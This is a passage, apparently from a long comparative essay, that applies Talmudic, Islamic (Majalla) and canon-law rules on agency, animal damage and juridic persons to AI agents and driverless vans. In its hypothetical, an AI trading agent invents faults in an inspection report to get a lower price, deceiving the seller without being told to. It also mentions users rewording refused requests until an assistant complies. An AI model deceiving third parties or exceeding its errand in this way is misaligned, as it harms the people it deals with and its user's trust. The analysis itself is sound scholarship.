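Isserles also cites a ruling that the sender is guilty if the agent is a known offender, since such a man will probably do as he is told. The Shach, who based the rule on the Torah's wording, saw no reason for an exception.

Isserles' exceptions mostly depend on whether the sender could expect to be obeyed. People generally expect software to do what they ask, so a trader who tells a program to forge a report can hardly say, as Falk's sender does, that he never thought it would do so.

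### The fire carried by a child

Ravina's test seems to conflict with the Mishnah about fire. The Fuchsberg Center's *Kiddushin, Daf Mem Bet, Part 5* explains that if someone sends fire with a deaf-mute, a mentally incompetent person or a minor, nobody is liable in a human court, although the sender is liable under the law of Heaven. But a minor is not bar chiyuva, so by Ravina's reasoning the sender should be as guilty as if he had lit the field himself.

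Tosafot answer that such people are outside the law of agency, so nothing they do can count as the sender's act. Abraham's *Kiddushin, Chapter 2, 5783, Lecture 24* reports that the Ritva, a medieval Spanish commentator, instead thought the sender in the Mishnah had only handed over the fire and had not told anyone to burn anything. If the sender had given that instruction, he might be guilty.

The *Nimukei Yosef*, a fifteenth-century commentary, treats a child too young to tell a stone from a nut as a kind of courtyard, so whoever sends the child is guilty. The Shach objected that a child, unlike a courtyard, does not belong to the sender. Jacob Lorberbaum, writing around 1800, defended the comparison by distinguishing two functions of agency. The first is to give an act legal effect, as when an agent betroths a woman for the sender, and a child cannot do this. The second is to make the sender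 guilty of a wrong he ordered, and a child can serve as the agent for this in the few cases where the Torah allows guilt to pass through an agent.

Lorberbaum's distinction would make it easier to hold people responsible for what they tell an AI system to do. On Tosafot's view, a user who orders a wrong through a machine, which lacks *da'at* (understanding), may be like the man who sent the fire with a child, whom a human court cannot hold liable. On Lorberbaum's view, the machine's lack of understanding does not protect the user.

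A court could also avoid the problem by treating the machine as a tool, since the law of agency isn't needed to decide who wrote a letter with a pen. This is less convincing for a system that composes the letter itself. The courtyard is a closer comparison, because it brings about a result its owner wants without the owner touching anything. But a courtyard is part of its owner's property, while the trader's AI agent probably runs on another company's computers.

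### When a machine declines

In 2019, Nevins found that machines met neither test, because they lacked the obligations that Ravina required and the free will that Rav Sama required. He thought whipping a driverless car for murdering a pedestrian would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for stealing a goat. Guilt therefore stayed with the person who gave the order. But he also imagined a future assistant that knew its owner was an alcoholic and refused to drive him to a liquor store without first consulting a relative or a doctor. He suggested that such machines might eventually qualify as full moral agents.

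AI systems began refusing requests before they had moral agency. Commercial assistants now often decline to help with things such as malware or forged documents, and they may give reasons, but the same system may agree once the user rewords the request. Nearly all rabbis would still agree with Nevins that machines have no obligations.

An AI system that can refuse but has no obligations is in the same position as the Israelite whom the priest sends. A user who orders it to do wrong is guilty by Ravina's test but may not be by Rav Sama's. If Rav Sama's test does clear the user, making a system better able to refuse would give its users a better defence when it failed to refuse.

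That depends on whether a trained refusal is what Rav Sama had in mind. Developers train AI systems to decline some requests, so one might say that the refusals belong to the developers. But a cash machine can only enforce a daily limit that the bank chose in advance, whereas an AI system can refuse a request that nobody at the company ever thought of. Parents also train their children to refuse things, and Rav Sama did not ask where an agent's wishes came from.

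The *Nimukei Yosef*'s example of a small child is a better guide. Toddlers often refuse things, yet the commentary says Rav Sama's phrase about acting or not acting, as one wishes, does not fit a child who cannot tell a stone from a nut. So Rav Sama must have meant that the one who refuses also needs some grasp of what it is refusing. An AI system can tell a stone from a nut and can explain why forgery is wrong, but, as with *'aql*, sensible speech is weak evidence of understanding in a machine.

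Rashi explains that Rav Sama's phrase refers to the agent's choice to do or not do the errand itself. A system's refusal to write malware therefore does not show that it could have refused to forge an inspection report. If someone gave the system the same order a hundred times and it always complied, it would be behaving like a courtyard on that errand, whatever else it refused. If it refused forty times, it would be harder to tell whether it had chosen to refuse or had done so by chance.

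A trained refusal probably should not excuse the user. Rav Sama was talking about human agents, and a person who chooses to help with a wrong has usually done something wrong himself. Even the Israelite who betroths a divorcee for a priest breaks the law against helping others to sin. If the user of a machine were excused, nobody would be left to blame. This argument is not conclusive, since the Mishnah about fire shows that the rabbis could accept a case in which no human court held anyone liable.

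### The false report, ordered and not ordered

Suppose first that the trader in Case A tells his AI agent to send the seller a report with invented faults. Jewish law forbids deceiving people in business. According to Isserles, the deception is the trader's own because the agent is not subject to the prohibition. According to the Shach, it is the trader's if the agent, like a courtyard, has no choice in what it does. If the agent could truly have refused, the trader is not guilty of the deception through it, but he is still the wicked partner Maimonides describes.

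If the agent had refused at first and the trader had reworded the order until it complied, Di Boton's ruling about intimidated agents would count against the trader, although it is odd to speak of intimidating software. The trader also does part of the wrong himself, because he pays a price he knows he got by lying and collects the machine.

In the original case, the trader asked only for a good price. A discussion of Maimonides' law of theft considers a similar case, in which a thief asks someone to slaughter a stolen animal and the man does it on the Sabbath, which is a further sin. The *Mishneh le-Melekh*, a commentary on Maimonides, assumes the thief had not asked for the slaughter to be done on the Sabbath. Siegel explains that the thief still owes the penalty for the slaughter, but the choice of day was not part of the errand. Similarly, the AI agent chose forgery as the means, which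 supports the division already drawn from the etrog and the pomegranate.

Ravina's case of the courtyard does not change this. In Rashi's example, the man is guilty because he shut the gate to steal the animal. A yard's owner does not become a thief merely because an animal strays in. Tosafot remark that a man does not acquire a stolen thing against his will, even if it is in his hand. But if the trader finds out about the report and decides to keep his 10,000, he is arguably like the man who shut the gate.

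If the trader had already caught the agent inventing documents, a rabbinic court might still find him less guilty than a Catholic confessor would. Under a ruling in the *Terumat ha-Deshen*, a fifteenth-century collection, a man who shows a known thief a tunnel to steal through does not have to pay for the loss, because he caused it only indirectly. The trader did not even show the agent a way to do wrong. He was careless to send a known forger on an honest errand, but the law of agency for transgression is about orders to do wrong, and he gave none.

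### Work on the Sabbath

If the trader is an observant Jew, he may want to give the agent its instructions on Friday afternoon and let it bargain through Saturday. A post on X asking about nearly the same case went viral, according to Axios' *Can Jews run AI on Shabbat?* (2026). Here it helps the trader if the agent is only a tool.

The Torah requires rest on the Sabbath for a Jew's household, including servants and animals. Drisha's *Automation and a Conceptual Framework for Melakha* (2022) cites a mishnah that records a dispute over work that starts before the Sabbath and continues into it. Beit Shammai, the school of Shammai, let people soak ink or dye plants on Friday only if the soaking would finish before the Sabbath began. Beit Hillel let it continue, and practice follows Beit Hillel. Nevins told Axios that farmers would set up channels before the Sabbath to water their fields. In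 his responsum, he explains that Jews are not responsible for work done by tools, as long as nobody manages it on the Sabbath.

A very independent system might not count as a tool. JNS's *Do Shabbat rules apply to smart devices* reports on a discussion of whether a smart home must rest like "your ox and your donkey". If it must, its owner would have to switch it off on Friday, so an AI system that resembled a living thing would give its owner a new duty.

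Rabbis treat a Jew's request that a non-Jew work on the Sabbath only as a breach of rabbinic law. But the commandment to keep the Sabbath does not bind non-Jews, so if a non-Jew could be a Jew's agent, Ravina's test would make the Jew guilty of the work under biblical law, as the priest is guilty through the Israelite. All Daf's *When Do We Say Ein Shali'ach l'Devar Aveirah?* answers with the commentary *Beis Meir*'s argument that Sabbath rest is a duty of a person's own body, which no agent can take over. The same reasoning would cover a machine, since the trader's own body is resting while his AI agent works.

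Nevins ruled that people may arrange for a smart machine to work before the Sabbath begins, if this does not spoil the character of the day. On the Sabbath itself, typing an instruction breaks biblical law, because it is a form of writing. Speaking one breaks only rabbinic law, and illness, human dignity or a religious duty can override the ban. One reason he gave for the milder rule is that the machine gathers its own information and works out its own course, so the speaker causes the work only indirectly. This independence could therefore help excuse someone who speaks to the machine on the Sabbath, but count against an owner who sets it to work beforehand, if it makes the machine like an ox.

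Nevins also cites the Talmud's advice to a traveller who is still on the road with his purse when the Sabbath begins. It is better to tie the purse to a donkey than to hand it to a minor or a mentally incompetent person, because "these are people" and the donkey is not. Nevins infers that a machine is better still. But the same passage prefers a non-Jewish companion to the donkey, because the owner must let his donkey rest, so it does not always favour using a non-person over a person.

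In the early twentieth century, some rabbis objected to Jews' vending machines selling goods on the Sabbath, because the owner was a party to each sale. Others replied that the owner did nothing that day, and their view prevailed. A trader's AI agent does more than a vending machine, since it makes offers itself. But if it settles the price on Saturday morning, the trader normally becomes the owner only when he collects the goods during the week.

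## Who pays for damage done by animals and machines

The rules about ordering a wrong through an agent do not settle who pays the 10,000 in Case B, because nobody told the van to hit the neighbour's wall. Muslim and Jewish jurists use separate rules for payment and guilt, so they can require a person who has done nothing wrong to pay. Most of their examples involve farm animals. A loose ox resembles a driverless van because it moves without orders and has no money of its own.

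### Debts that follow from causes

Islamic legal theorists distinguish two kinds of ruling. A *taklifi* ruling covers what an obligated person should do or avoid, so it does not apply to a small child. A *wad'i* ruling makes one thing the cause or condition of another, whoever is involved. For example, sunset makes the evening prayer due, and destroying someone's jar creates a debt for its price. A toddler who breaks the jar has not sinned, but he owes the money because a person can owe debts from birth.

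Under article 916 of the Majalla, a toddler who damages someone's jar must pay from his own property. If he has none, the jar's owner must wait until he does, and cannot claim the money from the guardian. Sitiris and Busari reverse this rule, writing that a child is not responsible for financial damage and that the guardian might be. Their version supports the argument that an owner should pay for damage done by a robot as a guardian pays for damage done by a child. Under the classical rule, the comparison is much less useful to the victim, who would have to wait until the robot had property of its own.

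### The doer and the causer

According to *Civil Responsibility* (2018), the Majalla is closer to a digest of opinion than to a modern legal code, and its provisions tend to be very specific. Article 888, for example, concerns a man who cuts the cord of a hanging lamp. He destroys the cord directly and the lamp indirectly, since the lamp breaks only when it lands. Jurists call someone who destroys a thing himself the direct doer (*mubashir*), and someone whose act leads to the destruction the indirect causer (*mutasabbib*).

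The direct doer pays even if he meant no harm. A man who slips and falls on a stall of pots owes for the pots. Article 93 of the Majalla, in the English translation *Ottoman Civil Code*, makes the indirect causer pay only if he acted "intentionally". That word is too narrow for the Majalla's own cases. Under article 924, a man who digs a well in the public road without permission must pay if an animal falls in, although he presumably meant no harm. If he digs on his own land, he owes nothing. So the causer's liability depends on whether he had the right to do what he did.

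When one man digs a well and another drives an animal into it, article 90 makes the second man pay, not the digger. Applying this rule mechanically to the van would leave the neighbour with nothing. The van broke the wall and its owner only brought about the situation, so the whole debt would fall on the van, which cannot owe anything.

Two other articles suggest a solution. Under article 925, a person who indirectly causes damage escapes liability only when another person destroys the thing by a voluntary act. Under article 922, a man who opens somebody's stable door must pay if the animal inside runs off and is lost. An animal cannot take on the debt, so the debt stays with the person whose wrongful act let the animal out.

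Sitiris and Busari also hold the owner liable, but they do so by treating the AI as an employee and the owner as an employer who answers for its mistakes. This fits the Majalla badly, because under article 89 the person who does an act is responsible for it, and the person who ordered it is not, unless he used compulsion. A human driver who hit the wall while running an errand would owe the 10,000 himself. The stable door is a better comparison, and it implies that an owner who replaces his driver with software may take on a liability that used to be the driver's.

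*Liability for Harm Resulting from the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a study from Al-Azhar University in Cairo, also draws on the law about animals. It concludes that AI systems are tools without liability of their own, and that makers, programmers and operators can all be liable if actual damage and the other elements of liability are present.

### By day and by night

In a hadith collected by both al-Bukhari and Muslim, the Prophet says that no compensation is due for injury done by a dumb beast. Article 94 of the Majalla has the same rule for damage that animals do of their own accord. But in another hadith, a camel belonging to al-Bara' ibn 'Azib, one of the Prophet's companions, ruined a garden, and the Prophet ruled that people must guard their gardens by day and that owners of livestock must pay for what their animals spoil at night. The Qur'an (21:78) also mentions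 David and Solomon judging a case about sheep that strayed into a field by night.

The twelfth-century judge Ibn Rushd, known in Latin as Averroes, counted four opinions on how these texts fit together. Malik and al-Shafi'i used the story of the camel to limit the general hadith, so an owner pays for crops that his animals ruin at night but not by day. Abu Hanifa followed the general hadith, so the owner pays nothing, day or night. Al-Layth ibn Sa'd, an eighth-century Egyptian jurist, made the owner pay for damage at any hour, but never more than the animals were worth. Under the fourth opinion, which Ibn Rushd traces to the caliph 'Umar, the owner pays unless the animal had broken loose.

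Strictly, the night rule is about crops. *Liability for Damage Caused by Animals in Islamic and Roman Law*, a modern comparison, still discusses cultivated land separately from other damage. But Sitiris and Busari give a good explanation of the rule. Farmers worked in their gardens by day and herders penned their animals at night, so the Prophet put the loss on whoever customarily kept guard at that time. If the custom changes, the ruling changes with it. People don't guard their garden walls against vans, and they expect vehicles to stay on the road at all hours. By this reasoning, the van's owner should be liable for damage it does by day as well as by night.

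Hanafi jurists, who were the most lenient about strays, were strict about public roads. The Majalla has a whole run of cases:

- Anyone who turns an animal loose on the public road is responsible for any injury it causes.
- A rider owes nothing for splashed mud or for a kick from the hind legs, which he could not have prevented, but he does answer for a collision.
- If the horse refuses the bit and the rider cannot hold its head, he is not responsible.
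- If an animal breaks loose and wanders into a neighbour's property of its own accord, the owner owes nothing.
- An owner who knows that his animal is eating someone's property, and does nothing, must pay.

According to *In the Comparative Law the Compensation of the Animal Damages*, Islamic law does not punish an animal for the damage it does, and the owner owes at most monetary compensation. The paper notes that some courts in the past did punish animals they found guilty, and even assigned them lawyers.

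### The ox that had never gored before

In Jewish law, liability for damage done by property begins with a duty to guard that property. Sefaria's *Mishnah Bava Kamma* lists four main categories of damage: the ox, the pit, fire, and *maveh*, which the rabbis of the Talmud took to mean either an animal's tooth or a human being. An ox is alive, a fire moves without being alive, and a pit stays where it is. All four tend to cause damage, and somebody is responsible for guarding them. If one of them does damage, the law holds that person liable as if he had actively helped to cause it.

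How much the owner pays depends on what the animal did. Eating a neighbour's cabbages or breaking pots while walking is normal behaviour for an ox. Rabbis call this kind of damage "tooth and foot", and the owner pays in full if it happens on the victim's property and nothing if it happens on a public road. Goring, pushing, biting, kicking and crouching on things are abnormal for a farm animal. For the first three occasions the ox counts as innocuous (*tam*) and its owner pays half. After three gorings, with a warning to the owner each time, it counts as forewarned (*mu'ad*) and the owner pays in full. Wolves, lions, bears, leopards and snakes are forewarned from the start, though Rabbi Elazar made an exception for tame ones, apart from snakes.

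The half payment can come only from the value of the attacking ox, while full payment comes from the owner's best property. Suppose an ox worth 20 zuz kills an ox worth 200, and the carcass is worth 100. The loss is 100, so the half payment would be 50, but the dead ox's owner gets only the attacking ox, worth 20, and bears the other 80 of the loss.

*Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 2 Mishnah 5* records a dispute over what the owner owes when an innocuous ox gores on the victim's own land. Rabbi Tarfon wanted full payment. He reasoned that the owner pays nothing for damage by tooth and foot on a public road but pays in full on the victim's land, so goring, which requires half payment even on the road, must surely require full payment on the victim's land. The Sages replied that an inference from the half payment on the road cannot produce more than a half.

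In Hadran's *Bava Kamma 15*, the rabbis of the Talmud conclude that an owner who had no warning pays half as a fine, meant to make people watch their animals. Courts outside the Land of Israel cannot impose such fines, although a victim who seizes payment may keep it. A person who admits the facts is also exempt from a fine, so Nevins suggests that a car owner who reports a crash to the authorities might owe nothing. But the confession seems to add nothing if the car's cameras have already recorded everything.

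Different rules apply when an animal harms a person. Under *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 5*, if an ox kills someone, the owner pays a ransom only if the ox was forewarned, but the court puts the ox to death in either case. A developer who withdraws a van after a fatal crash does something similar, without implying that the van is morally at fault. Under *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 3 Mishnah 10*, an owner owes nothing when his ox humiliates someone, although he would have to pay if he had done it himself. The owner of a chatbot that insults a customer could cite this rule.

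### Why an owner pays for an ox and not for a slave

Under Islamic law the toddler's estate owes for the jar, but under Jewish law the toddler owes nothing. According to *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 8 Mishnah 4*, anyone who injures a deaf-mute, a mentally incompetent person or a minor must pay, but these people are exempt if they injure someone else. Slaves and married women who injure someone may have to pay later, as with theft.

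The Mishnah records an argument between two ancient Jewish parties that helps explain why an owner pays for damage by some beings and not others. In the translation in Posen Library's *Pharisees and Sadducees Debate Halakhah*, the Sadducees complained that the Pharisees made a man pay for damage by his ox or donkey but not by his slave. They argued that a master had more reason to pay for his slave's damage, because he had to see that his slave kept the commandments and had no such duty towards his ox. The Pharisees replied that a slave has understanding and an ox does not. If the master had to pay, a slave he had angered could burn down somebody's stack of grain and the master would be liable.

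The reply gives two reasons, which apply differently to AI. If an AI system had understanding, its owner would no longer pay for the damage it did, just as a master does not pay for damage done by his slave. But a slave might one day be free and able to pay, and nobody expects that of a van, so treating the van as having understanding would leave the neighbour with no one to pay him. The worry about spite is more practical. As far as anyone knows, a van does not bear grudges, but a stranger might trick it with a false road sign to ruin its owner. A rabbi could use the Pharisees' reasoning to excuse the owner in that case, since the stranger has understanding.

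Nevins cites the *Mekhilta*, an early commentary on Exodus, on a man whose sheep graze in another man's field while someone else is watching them. The owner is exempt if he entrusted them to a competent person, but he must pay if he entrusted them to a deaf-mute, a mentally ill person or a minor, because he has in effect left them unguarded. By the same reasoning, one could say that the owner of the van must pay because he has entrusted it to software that lacks understanding.

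Still, a guard does not always need understanding. Elsewhere in the Mishnah, a man who locks his sheep properly in a pen owes nothing if they get out and do damage. A gate understands even less than a child, but a good one keeps the sheep in. Whether the van's software is more like the child or the gate depends on how well it drives.

### Cars without a driver

Rabbis had already disagreed about riders and horses. Asher ben Yehiel, a leading authority of around 1300 known as the Rosh, judged a case in which a wedding guest galloped up behind the bridegroom during the procession and ran into his horse, injuring it badly. The guest argued that everyone may ride on a public road. If his horse had done the damage, it would have counted as "foot", a category of damage that is exempt on public roads. The Rosh ruled that the guest had to pay, because nobody has permission to gallop through a public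 road and he had in effect struck the other horse with his own body.

Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz (1878–1953), known as the Hazon Ish, objected that a rider becomes part of the horse, not the other way round. According to Queens Jewish Link's *Car Accidents and Adam Hamazik*, most authorities nevertheless hold that the driver of an ordinary car does the damage himself, because he controls it. The Hazon Ish also held people liable for damage done by cars and motorised ploughs they had set in motion, even after they let go of the controls.

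In 2018, Rabbis Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka argued in the Israeli journal *Tehumin* that a self-driving car is different because it acts independently and in ways the user could not have foreseen. As Nevins reports, they begin with a comment on Sabbath work by the medieval scholar Nahmanides, who compares a ploughman's animal under its yoke to a tool in a craftsman's hand. A pack donkey, by contrast, walks of its own accord and only half attends to its driver. Sprung and Malka think a person who sends a car somewhere is more like the donkey driver.

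Sprung and Malka add cases from the law of damages. A man who sets a dog on his enemy has done something forbidden, but the bite is not directly his act. If he ties someone up in the path of a stream and releases the water, he is a murderer. If he starts a flood that might reach the victim later, he is not a murderer, because the water counts as a "second force". The owner of a fire is not fully liable if an exceptional wind carries it next door. Two people who collide while running in a park have both accepted the risk, and Sprung and Malka expect people to accept driverless cars on the road in the same way.

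Finally, Sprung and Malka consider indirect causation. Rabbis exempt a person from paying for *grama*, damage he causes at a distance, but make him pay for *garmi*, damage that follows directly, immediately and with certainty from what he does. Somebody who orders a car to take him to the office causes damage in none of these ways, so they conclude that users should not have to pay for freak accidents or failures they could not have anticipated.

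Most of this shows only that the user did not do the damage himself, which does not exempt the owner of a goring ox from paying. Nevins notes that Sprung and Malka's cases would still leave an owner with partial liability, as for an animal. Partial liability may be too low, since an owner pays in full for "foot" damage on a neighbour's land. The comparison with the runners doesn't help in Case B, because a jogger accepts some risk from other joggers, while the neighbour only built a wall on his own land.

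Nevins calls their presentation excellent but limited. They do not ask whether a machine's decisions belong to its owner or to an independent actor, or whether a machine can be innocuous or forewarned as an ox can. He also worries, in *From Mishpatim to MobileEye* (2019), that so many people contribute to a crash that the law might exempt them all, and he adds, "And yet someone must be responsible." His view is understandable, but the rabbis did not always share it. In Posen Library's *Mishnah Bava Kamma*, if one person brings the flame and another then brings the wood, the last to arrive pays, but if the wind fans the fire, everyone is exempt.

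Two other rabbis look to the owner. Yosef Zvi Rimon was asked about a self-driving car in Jewish Action's *The Next Frontier in Jewish Law*, and Queens Jewish Link quotes his answer at length. He classes the car as property that causes damage, like a bull. The owner could object that someone else programmed it, but one could reply that he had to make sure the programmer's work was up to standard. Rimon leaves open whether ownership alone makes someone liable, except in circumstances beyond his control, or whether he must also have been negligent. If negligence is required, the neighbour in Case B would have to show that the van's owner was careless.

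Rabbi David Ohayon, in Meshiv's *Autonomous vehicle with automatic driving*, compares a moving car to a fire. If the car needs a person to supervise it (level 3 of the industry's scale) and nobody does, the owner pays, as he would for a fire he left unguarded. If it is designed to drive unsupervised (levels 4 and 5), he is exempt. The more of the driving a manufacturer takes over, then, the less the victim can collect from the owner. But Ohayon adds that, according to some rabbis, an owner who uses the road knowing that state law would make him pay has accepted that law.

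### A van with a record

The ox is the best match for a machine whose behaviour changes with training because, unlike with a fire or a pit, its history matters. The rabbis also allowed for an ox that was dangerous only in certain conditions. If it had gored only on Sabbaths, it was forewarned for Sabbaths and still innocuous on weekdays. One explanation is that it did not recognise people in their Sabbath clothes. A van that has left the road three times in snow could likewise be forewarned for snow. If people brought other oxen near the ox on three Sabbaths and it did not gore them, it was no longer forewarned and its owner went back to paying half the damages.

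An ox picks up its habits alone, while developers usually train driving software on records from many vehicles and send the same version to all of them. Under the rule for oxen, a crash in another town would not count against this van. But the rabbis judged wolves and leopards by their kind, and two vans running identical software are more alike than any two wolves. It would make sense to treat each software version as a kind, so that a known fault makes every van running that version forewarned once its owner has heard about it. An update alone should not clear the record. The three quiet Sabbaths suggest that the new version first has to behave well in the conditions where the old one failed.

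Someone also has to receive the warning. When the owner of a goring ox is a minor or mentally incompetent, the court appoints a steward and gives the warning in the steward's presence, according to *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 4*. An alert on the dashboard of an empty van does not meet this requirement because nobody is there to see it.

Repeated failures increase what the owner must pay in both Hanafi and Jewish law, but a Hanafi court requires fewer of them. Under article 929 of the Majalla, the owner of an animal known to be destructive must pay if a local inhabitant has told him to tie it up and he lets it loose anyway. Article 928 has a similar rule for a wall that is about to fall. If the wall leans over a public road, any passer-by can give the warning, and the owner is liable only if he then had enough time to take it down. Suppose the van counts as an ox in Jewish law and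 breaks four walls on four different days, causing 10,000 of damage each time. The owner pays 5,000 for each of the first three walls and 10,000 for the fourth, so the neighbours recover 25,000 of the 40,000 they lost.

### The bill for the wall

The possible answers in Case B, for a wall on the neighbour's own land, are these:

| Law | What the van resembles | What the owner owes |
|---|---|---|
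| Jewish | The owner's own hand, as with the Hazon Ish's plough | 10,000 |
| Jewish | An ox breaking things as it walks | 10,000 |
| Jewish | An ox goring for the first time | 5,000 at most, and never more than the van is worth |
| Jewish | A forewarned ox | 10,000 |
| Jewish | A fire that its owner left unguarded | 10,000 |
| Jewish | A fire spread by a freak wind | Nothing |
| Islamic (Majalla) | An animal turned loose on the road | 10,000 |
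| Islamic (Majalla) | An animal that escaped by itself | Nothing, unless he ignored a warning |
| Islamic (Malik, al-Shafi'i) | An animal straying at night | 10,000 |
| Islamic (Malik, al-Shafi'i) | An animal straying by day | Nothing |
| Islamic (al-Layth) | Any straying animal | 10,000, or the van's value if that is lower |

Islamic law gives the firmer answer. The owner sent the van onto a public road with nobody in charge of it, which is very close to turning an animal loose there, so he owes 10,000. The Majalla excuses a rider who is in the saddle and cannot hold the horse, but nobody was controlling the van, so the owner could not use that excuse even if the software failed without warning. A government licence for driverless vans would show that he had a right to use the road, but a rider has that right too and still pays for collisions.

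If the van had been parked in the owner's yard and a fault had started the engine, it would resemble an escaped animal, and the time of day would matter. A judge who followed Malik and extended the night rule to walls would charge the owner 10,000 if the damage happened at three in the morning and nothing if it happened at three in the afternoon. A Hanafi judge would charge him nothing at either hour.

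Under Jewish law, the van does not fit either kind of animal damage well. It had no intent to do harm, unlike a goring ox, but driving through walls is not normal for vans in the way that treading on pots is normal for oxen. Because the behaviour was unusual, a rabbinic court would probably treat a first crash like a goring and charge the owner half the damage, 5,000, if it could impose a fine at all. An owner who had kept the software up to date and the brakes in order could argue that this was equivalent to locking an ox's gate properly, and that he owed nothing. If he had ignored a recall notice, he would be like someone who leaves a fire unguarded, and would owe the full 10,000.

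The cap matters most for cheap vehicles. If the van is worth 3,000 and this is its first crash, the neighbour can take the van or its price but must cover the other 7,000 himself.

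## Legal personality for things that are not human beings

Unlike a parish, a van cannot own or owe money, so the neighbour in Case B needs a human being or a company to pay for his wall. Muslim, Catholic and Jewish jurists all had to decide who owns a building or fund that outlives the people who run it, and some writers now want to extend those answers to AI systems.

### Where a debt is kept

Muslim jurists place a debt in the debtor's *dhimma*, a notional container for obligations. If a baker owes a miller 100 silver coins, no particular coins in the baker's house belong to the miller. The debt stays in the baker's dhimma until he pays, even if his house burns down with all his money in it. The word means a covenant, and Hanafi theorists connected it with Qur'an 7:172, where God asks the descendants of Adam whether He is their Lord and they say yes. On this account, a newborn has a dhimma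 because she is human, and a building cannot have one.

Jurists disagreed about whether a dhimma survives death. In one hadith, the Prophet declined to lead the funeral prayer for a man who had died in debt until a companion, Abu Qatada, took on the debt. Most jurists concluded that anyone may guarantee the debts of a person who died penniless. Abu Hanifa thought such a guarantee void, because a debt must attach to either a living person or property, and the debtor had died leaving none.

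The founder of an endowment (*waqf*) gives up the right to sell a property or leave it to his heirs, and dedicates its income to a purpose such as a school. Malikis say that the founder still owns the property, Shafi'is that it belongs to God, and many Hanbalis that it belongs to the beneficiaries if he named them. None of these schools treats the endowment itself as the owner. Hanafi jurists said that an endowment has no *dhimma* (the legal capacity to hold rights and owe debts). If the administrator borrowed money with a judge's permission to repair the school's roof, he personally owed the lender and recovered the money from the endowment's income.

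Some Shafi'i jurists went further and compared a mosque to a free person, who can own things. A donor could therefore give a mosque a carpet, and the administrator would accept it on the mosque's behalf. The public treasury (*bayt al-mal*) also had its own income and debts. It supported foundlings, and in Hanafi law it paid compensation for some of a judge's honest mistakes. The caliph 'Umar compared himself, in handling this money, to an orphan's guardian, who manages property that is not his.

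### The dispute over companies

In a classical partnership, the partners own the goods jointly, a partner who buys on credit owes the price himself, and a partner's death ends the arrangement. A modern company owns the goods itself and survives its shareholders. If it fails, its creditors usually cannot take the shareholders' houses.

Mustafa al-Zarqa, a Syrian jurist, argued that classical law already recognised artificial persons in the endowment and the treasury, though it had no name for them. Taqi Usmani, a Pakistani jurist and former judge, added the estate of a man who died owing more than he owned. The creditors have claims on it, but the dead man can no longer own it and the heirs do not own it yet. Usmani accepted limited liability for public companies, but not for private ones, whose few shareholders can easily follow the firm's affairs. Imran Ahsan Khan Nyazee, a Pakistani scholar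 of Islamic law, objects that a dhimma belongs to human beings and that the classical jurists explained all these cases without inventing an artificial person.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy accepted limited companies in a 1992 resolution because people who deal with such a company know that its liability stops at its capital, so nobody deceives them. That reason applies to a supplier who signs a contract, but not to someone whose wall the company's lorry knocks down.

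### Juridic persons in canon law

The Latin Church's code covers most of the law on non-human legal personality in canons 113 to 123. Besides physical persons, it recognises juridic persons, which have the rights and obligations that suit their nature. The Catholic Church as a whole and the Apostolic See have their standing by divine ordinance. Every other juridic person gets its status either from the law itself, as a parish does once the bishop has lawfully set it up, or from a decree of the competent authority.

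A juridic person is either a group of people, with at least three members when it is set up, or a set of goods, such as a foundation. Its purpose must fit the Church's mission and go beyond the purposes of the individuals involved. Under canon 114, the authority may grant the status only where the aim is truly useful and the means seem sufficient to achieve it. So a bishop should not create a foundation to run a hospital if the foundation has no money.

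A juridic person acts only through human beings. Canon 118 specifies who represents it, and canon 115 requires one or more people, or a college, to direct a foundation. When a parish needs a new roof, the parish priest signs the contract and the parish owes the roofer. If the priest moves away, the parish still owes the money. A juridic person lasts indefinitely unless the competent Church authority suppresses it or it has been inactive for a hundred years.

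Canonists accepted that a parish could owe debts, but they did not conclude from this that it could sin. In 1245, Pope Innocent IV forbade excommunicating a whole corporation because the sentence would also fall on innocent members. Canon 1281 similarly separates payment from fault. If an administrator's act is unlawful but legally valid, the juridic person must answer for it and can then bring a claim against the administrator.

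### Corporations in Jewish law

The Temple in Jerusalem owned property, which its treasurers managed. According to the Talmud, the rules against interest and overcharging did not apply to that property, because the Torah forbids wronging one's "brother" and the Temple treasury did not count as one.

Modern rabbis have faced the same problem with companies. Jews may not charge each other interest, so if a Jew lends at interest to a company whose shareholders are Jews, a rabbi has to decide whether the borrower is the company or its shareholders. Joseph Rosen (1858–1936), known as the Rogatchover, treated the company as separate from its shareholders, so the prohibition does not apply. Yitzchak Yaakov Weiss (1902–1989) treated the shareholders as partners in the business, which makes the loan forbidden.

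Moshe Feinstein (1895–1986), a leading American authority, asked who owes the debt rather than whether the company is a person. He allowed a Jew to lend to a company at interest, because no human being is personally bound to repay. He did not allow the company to lend at interest to a Jew, because that borrower is personally bound.

### An artificial person with a human payer

Sitiris and Busari begin their proposal for AI with Sophia, a robot that Saudi Arabia granted citizenship in 2017, and ask whether citizenship gave it rights and responsibilities. They imagine a man who sues a humanoid robot for injuring him. The court serves papers on the robot, which has to file a defence and answer written questions. They suggest that these questions would be about its programming, data and decision process, whereas a human defendant would be asked about experiences and beliefs. They also ask whether,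 if the robot loses, the court should punish it or the user should be liable.

They deny that a robot has the capacity of a natural person, but find that "there has been the basis of artificial personality in Islamic law". They think AI could adopt it, on the principle that everything is permissible unless a text expressly forbids it. The owner or operator would pay compensation, depending on the task and the injury. The principle is weak support for this proposal. It may show that a government is free to create a new kind of legal person, but not that a robot already is one or that creating one would be wise.

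Sitiris and Busari's use of interdiction (*hajr*) has a related weakness, beyond the fact that a robot has no legal capacity to restrict. They cite a report that the Prophet interdicted his companion Mu'adh and sold his property to pay his debts. A court that interdicted a robot would have nothing to sell, which is presumably why they turn to the owner. But if the owner pays every time, the robot's legal personality adds little beyond making it a named party in court.

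*The Legal Effects and Implications of Granting Legal Personality to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares Iranian and European Union law, drawing on Ja'fari jurisprudence, and is more cautious. It finds that neither legal system recognises AI as a person, and that full personality is unnecessary at present and hard to reconcile with the need to attribute will and responsibility to someone. It suggests a "limited legal personality", with responsibility divided among producers, operators and regulators. The European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic persons" in 2017, but by 2020 it saw no need for them.

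### Resolution 258 and the papers behind it

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy had the question before it in Doha in May 2025. Resolution 258 makes the development and use of AI permissible by default, on six conditions:

1. The purpose, use, funding and results are lawful.
2. The AI brings benefit and prevents harm.
3. It does not insult beliefs, religions or their symbols.
4. It protects information, and both public and private rights and freedoms.
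5. It does not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
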